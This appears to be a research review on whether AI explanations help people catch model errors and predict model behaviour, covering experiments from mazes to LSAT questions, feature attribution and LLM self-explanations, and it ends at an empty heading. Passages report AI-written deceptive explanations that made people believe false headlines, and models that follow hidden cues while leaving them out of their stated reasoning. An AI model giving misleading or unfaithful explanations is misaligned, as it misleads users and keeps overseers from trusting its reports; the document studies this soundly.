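They describe an imaginary experiment in which participants see the details of 20 flights, along with an AI's prediction of whether each will be late, and decide which to book. The researchers tell participants that the AI is right 80% of the time and show them its confidence, but don't tell them how often flights are late or exactly what the confidence figure means. Participants never learn what happened to the flights. Those who see explanations follow wrong predictions more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.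 But even a perfect reasoner could not have worked out which flights to book from this information, so the researchers have no standard for judging whether participants relied on the AI too much.

Hullman and colleagues then checked 39 studies of decisions made with AI, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information to identify the best choice in at least one condition. Most also paid everyone the same regardless of performance, or scored participants by a different rule from the one used to set their pay.

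This objection undermines claims that people were biased, but it doesn't invalidate Haag's average. As Hullman and colleagues acknowledge, a properly randomised experiment can show that some form of help raised or lowered accuracy even if participants had no way to find the best answer. The objection may also explain why the average is so small. A list of the features behind a prediction is little use to someone who doesn't know how those features relate to flight delays or when the AI tends to be wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) offer some tentative support for this in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. They found that, in the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, results with explanations were better when participants also received outcome feedback.

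Even if real users such as Dr. D are often as poorly informed as the participants in these experiments, Hullman and colleagues argue that people outside the laboratory at least have their own goals and knowledge, and that an experimenter can't assume participants bring the same ones to a made-up task. Bansal's experiment handles this better than most, because workers knew how they would earn their bonus and found out the right answer each time. Explanations still didn't help them, although the AI made only seven or eight mistakes for them to learn from.

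### Older systems, older explanations

The AI in Bansal's experiment was a small language model that got a third of the LSAT questions wrong, and current models are far more capable. Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled also predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022. For 65 of the 370 results, the experimenters made up the advice instead of using a working AI.

It is unclear whether newer systems would raise or lower the averages. An AI that is better than its users leaves them fewer mistakes to correct, and the pooled results suggest that pairs then do worse than the AI alone. But the synergy results that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed improved from −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in the first half of 2023, while AI was also improving. They think researchers may have become better at designing experiments in which synergy was possible.

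Haag's average covers highlighted features, similar cases and counterfactuals, so it is weak evidence about newer systems that write out their reasons and answer questions about them. Written reasons can persuade people without helping them reject bad advice, as in Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment. But a written argument sometimes contains a step the reader can check, such as the claim that an LSAT answer follows from the second premise. Highlighted words in a beer review show what the model responded to, and the reader still has to decide whether the reviewer liked the beer.

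## When does an explanation help a person catch a machine's error?

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. Verifiability is how easily a person can check, with the material at hand, whether the answer is correct. Fok and Weld think most explanations have failed because they give people nothing to check.

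### A maze and a forecast

Suppose an AI says that a large maze has a path to the exit. Someone who sees only this answer has to trust it or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws the path, they can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, where finding a solution can take an extremely long time but checking one is quick.

Suppose an AI predicts that a defendant will commit another crime, and lists age and earlier arrests as its main reasons. A judge may agree that these things matter but cannot tell from the file what this defendant will do, because two people with identical files can behave differently. Even a complete account of the AI's reasoning would therefore not let the judge check the prediction.

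Many tasks lie between the two. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise for a film's special effects doesn't show that a critic liked the film, because the critic may go on to call it terrible. Some checks can also confirm an answer but not rule it out. A path drawn through a maze to the exit shows that there is a way out if it crosses no walls, but if it does cross one, the maze may still have another way out.

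When a person can check an AI's answers perfectly, even a poor AI is useful. Fok and Weld imagine a task with 1,000 possible labels for each image, where a person, Avery, is right 80% of the time and the AI 10%. If Avery accepts the AI's answer whenever it is right and otherwise works alone, Avery's expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. Avery doesn't need to know how the AI works, and an explanation used for checking doesn't have to match how the AI found its answer.

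Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, the person and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the others, the pair did not. In the remaining three, which include Bansal's results on reviews and LSAT questions, the pair did better than either alone, but also did so when the person saw only the AI's answer and confidence. These results perfectly fit the idea that explanations help when they allow verification, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were known.

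### Checking has to be worth the effort

People who can check an AI's answer may not bother. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe people as weighing the effort of each option against its benefits. Accepting the AI's answer takes almost no effort but risks a mistake, while checking it or doing the task alone takes work. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking much less work than doing the task unaided. They suspect that many earlier explanations failed because using them took about as much work as the task. For example, someone who has to check an AI's list of ingredients and add up the calories might as well estimate the calories in the meal directly.

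Five experiments tested this with online workers, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its path drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Everyone practised with feedback first but got none in the main part.

The first experiment had 340 participants and mazes of three sizes. In the smallest, 10 squares by 10, the drawn path made no detectable difference to over-reliance, presumably because people could easily find the way out themselves. In the largest, 50 by 50, the path reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected a reduction in the medium mazes, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

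The format mattered as much as the content. When another 170 people got the path in words ("left, up, right"), they accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no path at all. The words contained everything people needed to check the answer, but they had to trace each step onto the maze themselves. In a small follow-up, the drawn path turned blue once it had crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. This shows that people reject answers they can see are wrong, but the design isn't realistic, because software that can tell where a path breaks the rules could reject the path itself.

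In the largest mazes, 114 participants also accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. In the last experiment, 76 participants could give up part of their fee to get the AI's path as well as its answer. They gave up a larger share for a drawn path than for a written one, and more for a drawn path in medium mazes than in small ones.

Over-reliance therefore seems to be at least partly a choice, which people adjust according to the effort and reward involved. However, mazes make errors unusually easy to catch, because every mistake was visible as a broken wall. When a program explains a loan decision by highlighting the applicant's income, the loan officer has no comparable sign of a mistake to look for. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were perfect and the stakes were low, and that highlighted features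 in images or text may work differently.

### Picture puzzles and arguments

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared two tasks with definite right answers. In one, students looked at a grid of shapes, worked out the rules behind it and chose the missing picture. The other used logic questions from the LSAT. All the participants were science and engineering students who earned money for each correct answer.

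In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation, which was either a heatmap or a few written lines. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, when they saw the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed after the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. When the AI was wrong, students were right in 33.7% of cases both before and after they saw the explanation.

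In a second experiment, 100 other students each attempted ten hard puzzles. One group of 20 worked alone and scored 24.6%. The four groups with an AI that was right on six of the ten puzzles scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them. Students who read written reasons recovered from the AI's errors in 16.2% of cases, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the probability the AI gave each option. However, the differences in error recovery between the four groups were not significant (p = .055). The groups also worked on partly different puzzles, because the researchers had to choose puzzles on which each AI would get the same score.

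Written reasons worked far better on the LSAT. Eighty students, again 20 to a group, answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose questions on which the AI alone scored 60%.

| What students saw | Accuracy | Followed the AI when it was right | Error recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
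| Answer and reasons written by experts | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and reasons written by the AI | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who read the AI's reasons followed it more often when it was right and corrected it more often when it was wrong. In the hypothetical hundred cases, the useful explanation had both effects, unlike the persuasive one. The students still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

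These reasons may have helped partly because they covered every option. The researchers asked ChatGPT to say, in a sentence or two for each option, what the option claimed and how it related to the argument, so students could compare the AI's choice with its account of the alternatives. Fok and Weld had guessed that explanations like this would help. In their example, an AI says which of three exits is nearest. They suggest that drawing the path to that exit won't help much, because another might be nearer, but drawing the shortest path to all three would. Cohen and colleagues didn't test whether covering every option was why the reasons helped. The expert reasons from Bansal's experiment also covered every option and helped much less, but they made a plausible case even for the wrong options.

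The result needs repeating with more people and more questions, since each student saw only four AI errors. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for error recovery as for overall accuracy. This is probably a copying mistake, so the difference in recovery is less certain than the difference in accuracy. No group answered the LSAT questions without the AI, so the experiment can't strictly establish synergy. Still, students who scored 48.5% with the AI's answer would be unlikely to have scored above 72.5% without it.

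The experiments also can't show why explanations helped with arguments but not with pictures. Cohen and colleagues suggest that comparing words with words is easier than translating them into shapes. But the explanations for the two tasks also came from different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which explained the puzzles, sometimes had such trouble counting the shapes that the researchers put the numbers into its instructions.

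### Finding the faulty step

The format in which a language model presents its reasoning may affect how easily readers find a mistake. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, logic and general knowledge problems in six formats. They kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six, then planted a single error in some of the solutions. Fifty participants, recruited in university classes, looked for the faulty step and later named their favourite format.

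| Format | Named as favourite | Saw an error in a correct text | Found the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Smaller questions, solved in order | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A plan, then its steps | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| The majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
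| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |

Almost half the participants preferred a plan or a series of smaller questions, but they judged plain text more accurately. They missed many more errors in plans than in plain text. They found nearly as many errors in the smaller questions as in plain text, but more often saw errors that weren't there. They most often named the smaller questions as the best format for locating errors.

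These rates come from very few judgments. Each participant saw each format only once in this part of the experiment, so the gap in false alarms between plain text and smaller questions is a difference of about three people. Participants read all six versions of the same problem in a row, which must have made the later ones easier to check. They also knew they were looking for mistakes, unlike someone who opens a chatbot to get an answer. The large difference between plain text and plans in finding errors is harder to dismiss, though Lim and colleagues used only one model and one set of instructions for each format.

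### Reasons that add no evidence

Readers of a forecast have no faulty step to find. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 online participants predicted either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. In each of 20 cases, they saw a short table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time, and then learned the correct answer after responding. Some also read GPT-4o's reasons, which the researchers had asked it to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

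Reasons made people follow the AI more often but did not make them measurably more accurate (p = 0.44). The increase in reliance was clearest for neutral reasons and tapered off when the reasons were extremely persuasive, perhaps because people found them overdone. More persuasive reasons did not lower accuracy either, although the researchers had predicted they would. On closer analysis, much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. Between 22% and 24% of people who read persuasive reasons beat the AI, compared with 30% of those who saw no reasons, but this difference could be due to chance.

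Mishra and colleagues found something similar with used cars. When the AI's separate verdicts, based on a car's photographs and its specifications, agreed, people took the agreement as confirmation and rejected wrong advice less often (25.0%, compared with 37.5% when they saw only the overall verdict). The researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right. Both verdicts came from the same model, so this may be another case of people counting shared evidence twice. The researchers point out that neither the separate verdicts nor the written reasons gave people new evidence about the car.

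Exam problems, by contrast, have answers that an expert could check. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam to high-school graduates who mostly could not solve them. The AI answered half of the problems correctly. Five groups of 25 people saw either the answer alone, the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

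In a study by Palod and colleagues, people judged 53.8% of a model's answers correctly when they saw the answer alone, and 60.4% when they also saw either the model's full reasoning or arguments for and against the answer. Those accuracy figures imply that the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 76%, but acceptance of wrong ones only from about 53% to 55%. Arguments on both sides lowered acceptance of wrong answers to about 47%, which makes them the better choice where accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm. Palod and colleagues conclude that the reasoning was persuasive but not informative, and that only arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't quite support this, because the full reasoning improved accuracy just as much. With so few people in each group, though, any of these differences could be due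 to chance.

### Reasons meant to mislead

In the experiments so far, the AI's mistakes were unintentional. For *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 write arguments for false verdicts. The 1,192 participants rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict with or without reasons, and could then change their rating. About half the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

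A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points, and misleading reasons raised it by another 0.3. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.7 points, and misleading reasons lowered it by another 0.7. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were no better protected. Those who said they knew the topic well were, if anything, more likely to believe a false headline after reading misleading reasons for it.

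The misleading reasons also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest this is because falsehoods are more novel and emotional. A simpler possibility is that many people already leaned towards the right answer, so honest reasons could not change their ratings as much.

People believed false headlines less, by about a third of a point, when the verdict would not have followed from the stated reason even if that reason were true. A reader can notice this kind of flaw in the logic without looking anything up. Flawed logic made no significant difference to belief in true headlines. The trivia half of the experiment deserves some caution because at least one item has its labels reversed. Danry and colleagues count "the black box in a plane is black" as true and the statement that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange.

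Misleading explanations can also make people worse at tasks that involve pictures. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which deliberately wrong explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. In another experiment, on architectural styles, people who had seen wrong explanations also did worse later without the AI.

People are better protected from an AI's errors when they can check its reasons against independent evidence. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants could open two passages of evidence next to the AI's verdict. Explanations did not make them accept more wrong verdicts, and many said they used the passages to recognise convincing but misleading reasons. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment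 by Kim and colleagues with a similar result. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the AI cited sources or when its wrong explanations contained visible contradictions.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a document. Showing them relevant passages or an AI-written explanation made them faster without making them measurably less accurate overall. The passages made them rely on the AI less, while the explanation made them rely on it more. When the answer was a list or a summary, which can't be checked against a single passage, people were somewhat less accurate with either kind of help than with the document alone.

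### Could the verifiability claim be wrong?

Fok and Weld admit that their theory may seem obvious. If "lets people verify the answer" just means "helps people tell right answers from wrong ones", no experiment could contradict it. The theory makes a testable prediction only if someone decides in advance which explanations let people verify an answer.

On that reading, the claim fits the results on forecasts. Nobody can verify from a table of facts that a student will pass, and Marusich's participants gained nothing from the reasons. Written reasons did help participants in the used-car experiment, which is consistent with the claim because the claim is about synergy and those participants still did worse than the AI alone.

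The LSAT results are harder to explain by whether people could check the AI's reasons. Fok and Weld had classed the written arguments in Bansal's LSAT experiment as not allowing verification, but Cohen's students then read ChatGPT's written reasons for the same kind of question and did much better than the AI alone. ChatGPT's reasons may have been checkable when the earlier ones were not, but so far the only evidence for this is the result it is supposed to explain. Vasconcelos and colleagues' suggestion that Bansal's LSAT arguments were too complicated to be worth checking has the same problem, since nobody measured how much effort checking them took.

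The claim seems to err in the other direction on the picture puzzles. The right picture follows from a rule, and a student who reads the rule can test it on each row of the grid, so by the claim, written reasons should have helped, but they didn't. Perhaps matching words to shapes took too much effort, as with the written maze paths, or perhaps the model often stated the wrong rule. Both possibilities are reasonable, but they were suggested only after the result was known.

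The exam problems raise a different difficulty for Fok and Weld's theory. If the small gain from the model's full reasoning was real, the reasoning helped even people who could not solve the problems, perhaps because they could notice whether the steps were consistent. Fok and Weld can explain this because they treat verifiability as a matter of degree, which makes their theory more plausible but harder to refute.

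A fairer test would measure checking separately. One group could solve the problems alone while another judged the AI's answers with its explanations, and both groups would be timed. If checking were much faster than solving and reasonably accurate, the theory would predict that a third group, free to use the AI as they liked, would catch more of its errors. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes part of what this test would need, a score for how well an explanation helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Used alone, though, that score is close to a measure of the outcome the theory is supposed to predict.

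Vasconcelos and colleagues have come closest to running this kind of test. They chose the size of the mazes and the format of the paths beforehand and registered most of their predictions, including the one about medium mazes, which turned out to be wrong.

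## Do interpretability methods tell people how the model will behave?

The path drawn on a maze helped people check one answer, but it gave them no information about how the AI would do on the next maze. A bank considering a model for loan decisions needs to know how the model will treat new applicants and where it is likely to make mistakes. Developers of interpretability methods, which aim to make a model's workings understandable, often promise this knowledge. Researchers usually test the promise by measuring simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's answers to new cases after studying some of its other answers, with or without explanations.

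### How the main methods work

Shapley values, a widely used form of feature attribution, come from a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Suppose a model uses income and debt to estimate that an applicant has a 70% risk of default, while its average estimate for all applicants is 20%. Shapley values divide the difference of 50 points between the two facts. The program first has to find out what the model would estimate from one fact alone. Most models can't leave a fact out, so the program fills the gap with other applicants' values and averages the results. Say this gives 30% with the applicant's own income and other people's debts, and 40% with the applicant's own debt and other people's incomes. The value of feature i is then

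φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features and v(S) is the average estimate when only the features in the set S keep the applicant's own values. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in it. In effect, the formula adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages how much feature i changes the estimate when its turn comes. Two features have only two orders. Income raises the estimate from 20% to 30% if it comes first and from 40% to 70% if it comes second, so its value is (10 + 30)/2 = 20 points. Debt gets (20 + 40)/2 = 30 points.

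These values divide the credit for one estimate among the inputs, but they are a poor guide to how the estimate would change if an input changed. A second model might estimate 40% from income alone, 50% from debt alone and 70% from both. Its Shapley values would also be 20 and 30, so nobody could tell the two models apart from the explanation. But if the applicant's debt were like other people's, the first model's estimate would fall to 30% on average and the second's to 40%.

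LIME builds a simple approximation of the model around a single case. It makes many slightly altered copies of the case, collects the model's answer to each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) showed people the five features that mattered most, with their weights. The weights indicate which small changes would push the answer up or down. They hold only near the original case, and what counts as "near" depends on how the programmer chose to alter the case. If a model ignores income differences above some threshold, a sum fitted below that threshold will mislead people about richer applicants.

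For images, a program can calculate how much a slight change in each pixel would shift the model's answer, and show the result as a heatmap. In a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, these sensitivities, called gradients, are the weights w₁ and w₂. In a deep network, they differ from image to image, and they can be close to zero even for the decisive pixels if the model's confidence is already so high that a slight change barely affects it. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, works from a late layer of the network and gives a coarser map.

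Hase and Bansal's program found a counterfactual explanation by sampling altered versions of the case, keeping those that the model answered differently, and choosing the one with the fewest edits. It then showed the edits step by step. This explanation shows a person only one way to change the model's answer. For example, an applicant might learn that $5,000 more income would have been enough, but not whether paying off a debt would also have worked.

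If the model is simple enough, people can read it directly. For example, they can answer all of these questions from a formula that adds $350,000 to an apartment's price for every bathroom, as long as the formula has few enough terms to work with.

### Heatmaps that ignored the model

An explanation can be faithful to a model without being useful. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) points out that a complete list of a network's parameters would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it. A simple rule might be easy to follow but misdescribe the model.

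Some heatmaps don't show what a network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, proposed a test that replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer, then redraws the heatmap. Everything the network has learned is in its weights, so a map that stays the same can't be showing what it learned. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the test. A map can look convincing merely because it traces the edges of objects in the picture, regardless of how the model uses them.

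*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the test's results depend on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the right object and passed the test. So the 2018 result was a good reason to distrust some maps in some settings, but it didn't establish a ranking of methods.

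Some developers have since built networks whose answers they can trace to patches of the image. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes one such network, and its maps did change when the researchers scrambled the weights. Other developers look for concepts, which are recurring visual patterns, such as a beak or a tail, that a network responds to.

*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines concepts with a direct test. Its program first finds a small set of internal features that is enough to reproduce the network's answer. It then uses heatmaps such as Grad-CAM to estimate which part of the image each feature responds to, blurs that part, and accepts the estimate only if the feature switches off. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that blurring can still mislead, since a feature may switch off merely because the blurred image looks unlike anything the network saw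 in training.

### Predicting the model's next answer

Hase and Bansal ran one of the first careful tests of simulatability, or how well people can predict a model's answers. The 32 participants were undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. Each tried to predict the answers of one of two models. One model sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and the other used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. In one version of the test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's answers and then predicted its answers to new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In the other version, they predicted how the model would answer after a case was edited. The model was wrong on half the cases, so participants couldn't do well just by giving the right answer.

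Of the five methods, LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11 points, from 71% to 82%, but by only 1 point on the reviews. Explanations that compared each case with a typical example, or prototype, raised accuracy on edited cases by about 10 points. Nothing else made a clear difference. Both results are uncertain because the researchers made 20 comparisons, and we would expect one to look significant by chance. Colin and colleagues also object that everyone saw the explanations after some practice, and the practice itself may have helped. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped with edited cases. Similarly, participants in Lim and colleagues' experiment preferred formats that hid more errors.

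*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) repeated the census test with a program in place of the participants. After training on 1,000 cases, the program predicted the model's output perfectly with LIME explanations and 89% of the time without them. However, it saw the explanation of each case it had to predict. Hase and Bansal had avoided this because a LIME explanation can give away the answer, so the program's result may not mean that people failed to use most of what LIME offered.

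Colin and colleagues gave each person only one kind of explanation and took it away for the test. They recruited 1,150 online workers and kept about 240 for each of three tasks. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers to seven new ones. During training, some saw one of six kinds of heatmap, some saw no explanation, and a control group saw maps unrelated to the model.

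The first model told huskies from wolves by looking at the background. Averaged over the three tests, people who had seen no explanation predicted its answers correctly 62% of the time, and people who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps 82% of the time. The second model classified leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart by shape, and the best heatmaps raised people's accuracy at predicting it from 75% to 85%. The third model confused kit foxes with red foxes. No heatmap helped people predict its answers. Those who saw Grad-CAM scored 54%, and those who saw no explanation scored 60%.

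The researchers also scored each method's faithfulness by deleting the pixels it ranked highest and measuring how much the model's confidence fell. Methods with better scores were, if anything, less useful to people. This is weak evidence of a trade-off between faithfulness and usefulness, since only six methods were tested, but it undermines the practice of choosing a method by its faithfulness score.

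Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show which part of the image affects the model's decision but not which feature of that part matters. If the ears are highlighted for both species, people still can't tell whether the model is using their width or their shape. If so, concepts should help more. Geng and colleagues have since run a similar experiment with 465 people. Their concepts raised participants' accuracy from 68% to 85% on huskies and wolves, while two older concept methods, ACE and CRAFT, gave no clear benefit. On otters and beavers, accuracy was 98% with the new concepts and 89% without them, but the researchers report a significant advantage only over the older methods.

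On the foxes, people did slightly worse with the new concepts (84%) than without them (86%). So showing people *what* the model responds to hasn't solved the problem either. But the fox task was much easier this time, which left little room for improvement.

### Reading a model without catching its mistakes

With a readable model, faithfulness is not in doubt. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) tested whether people use such a model better in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Across four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group could read the formula, while the other half saw only the input features and the predicted price. The researchers built the two models to give the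 same prices for nearly all the apartments, so that the groups differed only in what they knew about the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw 12 apartments. Those who had a model's help guessed its answer, then saw the answer and gave their own estimate. People who could read the two-feature model's formula were clearly the best at guessing their model's answers. On ordinary apartments, they did not follow those answers more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula, although doing so would have helped them.

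The last apartment tested whether people would catch a bad prediction. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model valued it at $1.5 million, largely because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who were shown a formula could see why the price was too high, yet their own estimates stayed closer to it than those of people who weren't shown one. Those with the two-feature formula settled on $1.48 million on average.

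A second experiment, with lower prices, gave the same result. In the third, people made their own estimate before they saw the model's, and the disadvantage of the readable models did not appear. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula showed people so many numbers that they overlooked the unusual apartment. In the fourth experiment, the disadvantage disappeared for participants who saw a message pointing out the unusual apartments.

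The evidence of harm is therefore limited to one kind of mistake under some conditions. In the first experiment, all the groups with a model did about equally well on another unusual apartment, one with two bathrooms. But a readable formula didn't make people better at catching the model's large mistakes in any of the experiments. The remedy that worked drew attention to the apartment, and people could use it without knowing anything about the model.

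### A language model's account of itself

Nobody can read a large language model as a formula, but it can explain its own answers in writing. Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether models mention what influenced their answers by adding cues to the questions, such as a hint that the user favoured one option. The models often followed a cue but left it out of their explanations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported the same problem in models that reason at length before they answer.

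Tests of this kind work only if the cues sway the models, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that newer models are swayed less and less. It quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledges that it lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a language model may answer the same question differently on another run, so a single mismatch between answer and explanation proves little.

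Mayne and colleagues instead measured whether explanations help to predict the model. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of people from seven datasets and asked questions such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other language models then predicted how each model would answer for a similar person who differed in one or two details. They did this once with only the original answer to go on and once with the explanation as well. The researchers scored the benefit as

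gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

which is the share of wrong predictions that the explanation removed. An increase from 70% to 79% would give 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model that wrote the explanations.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, because explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped predictors less. But in all five model families, the other model's explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. For the Claude models, for example, the gain was 30.2% with the model's own explanations and 28.0% with another model's. Most of what the predictors learned was therefore information that another capable model could give in defence of the same answer.

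Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Explanations were least informative on moral dilemmas like this, with an average gain of 6%, and most informative on diabetes, with 43%.

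The benefit may disappear outside such tidy datasets. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked at unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, and found that explanations from two ordinary Qwen models did not help other models predict what the Qwen models would do. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the explanations became specific, confident and often wrong.

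In all these tests, the predictors were language models. People seem to get less from the same kind of explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers saw its answer to one question and guessed its answer to a variation, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct guesses in 700, which could be chance. Their confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

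Some participants did better because the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, but a plausible detail misled others. One participant read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

Hong and Roth describe this as an improvement for both people and language models, but its size varied greatly. Across all the explanations tested, a weaker language model gained about 30 points and a stronger one about 15. On the questions people also answered, a language model made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, while coin tosses would have matched half the time.

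*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution about using language models in place of people. When language models had to predict how a smaller model would classify a text, they mostly classified the text themselves, and explanations changed their predictions only a little. On film reviews they gave the correct label almost every time, even though the smaller model was wrong in half the cases. When the researchers replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_1", the best-scoring explanation was one that revealed the hidden name. Classifying the text directly would tend to hide the value of a good explanation, so that shortcut doesn't undermine the gains that Mayne and colleagues found. But a language model can still score well or badly for reasons that have nothing to do with how a person would use the explanation.

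### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside a network instead of its inputs and outputs. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first one's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at any time. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts or images that activate it.

People can find a feature's label convincing and still predict badly from it. Geng and colleagues found a feature in an image network that responded to the ears of foxes and also to the tops of churches, perhaps because both are triangular. Someone who saw only the foxes and labelled it "fox ears" would not have expected it to respond to a church. Other features were active in most images of a class but rarely needed to reproduce the network's answer. In one network, a feature was active in 93% of the images of one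 class, but the program selected it for only 9%. A person who saw only that it was active would have overestimated its importance.

Guo and colleagues join a recent call to judge this research by whether it improves performance on concrete tasks, and they do this with their value-of-information framework. They based their example on work by Marks and colleagues, who used a mechanistic technique to detect a harmful bias a model had learned in training. Guo and colleagues trained one network on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them. The task was to tell the networks apart using a text and the labels of the features that mattered most for that text.

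Three features contained nearly all the information that an ideal judge could have used, but the actual judge, another language model (Qwen3-14B), got much less from them. One or two features did not raise its accuracy, three raised it by 2 points, and five raised it by 4. The method had found the evidence of the bias, but the judge mostly failed to recognise it. Because the judge was a model standing in for a person, a human auditor might do better or worse.

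These methods may be better suited to this kind of diagnosis, which is a more modest goal than predicting every answer. An auditor who wants to know whether a model has learned something harmful needs only a few telling features. To repair the model, the auditor would also need to know that removing a feature changes what the model does. The blurring test in *VisionLogic* provides part of that evidence by linking a feature to something in the image. Geng and colleagues also checked that the selected features alone were enough to produce the original answer. They used these tests to explain the networks, not to repair them.

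### How much people's predictions improved

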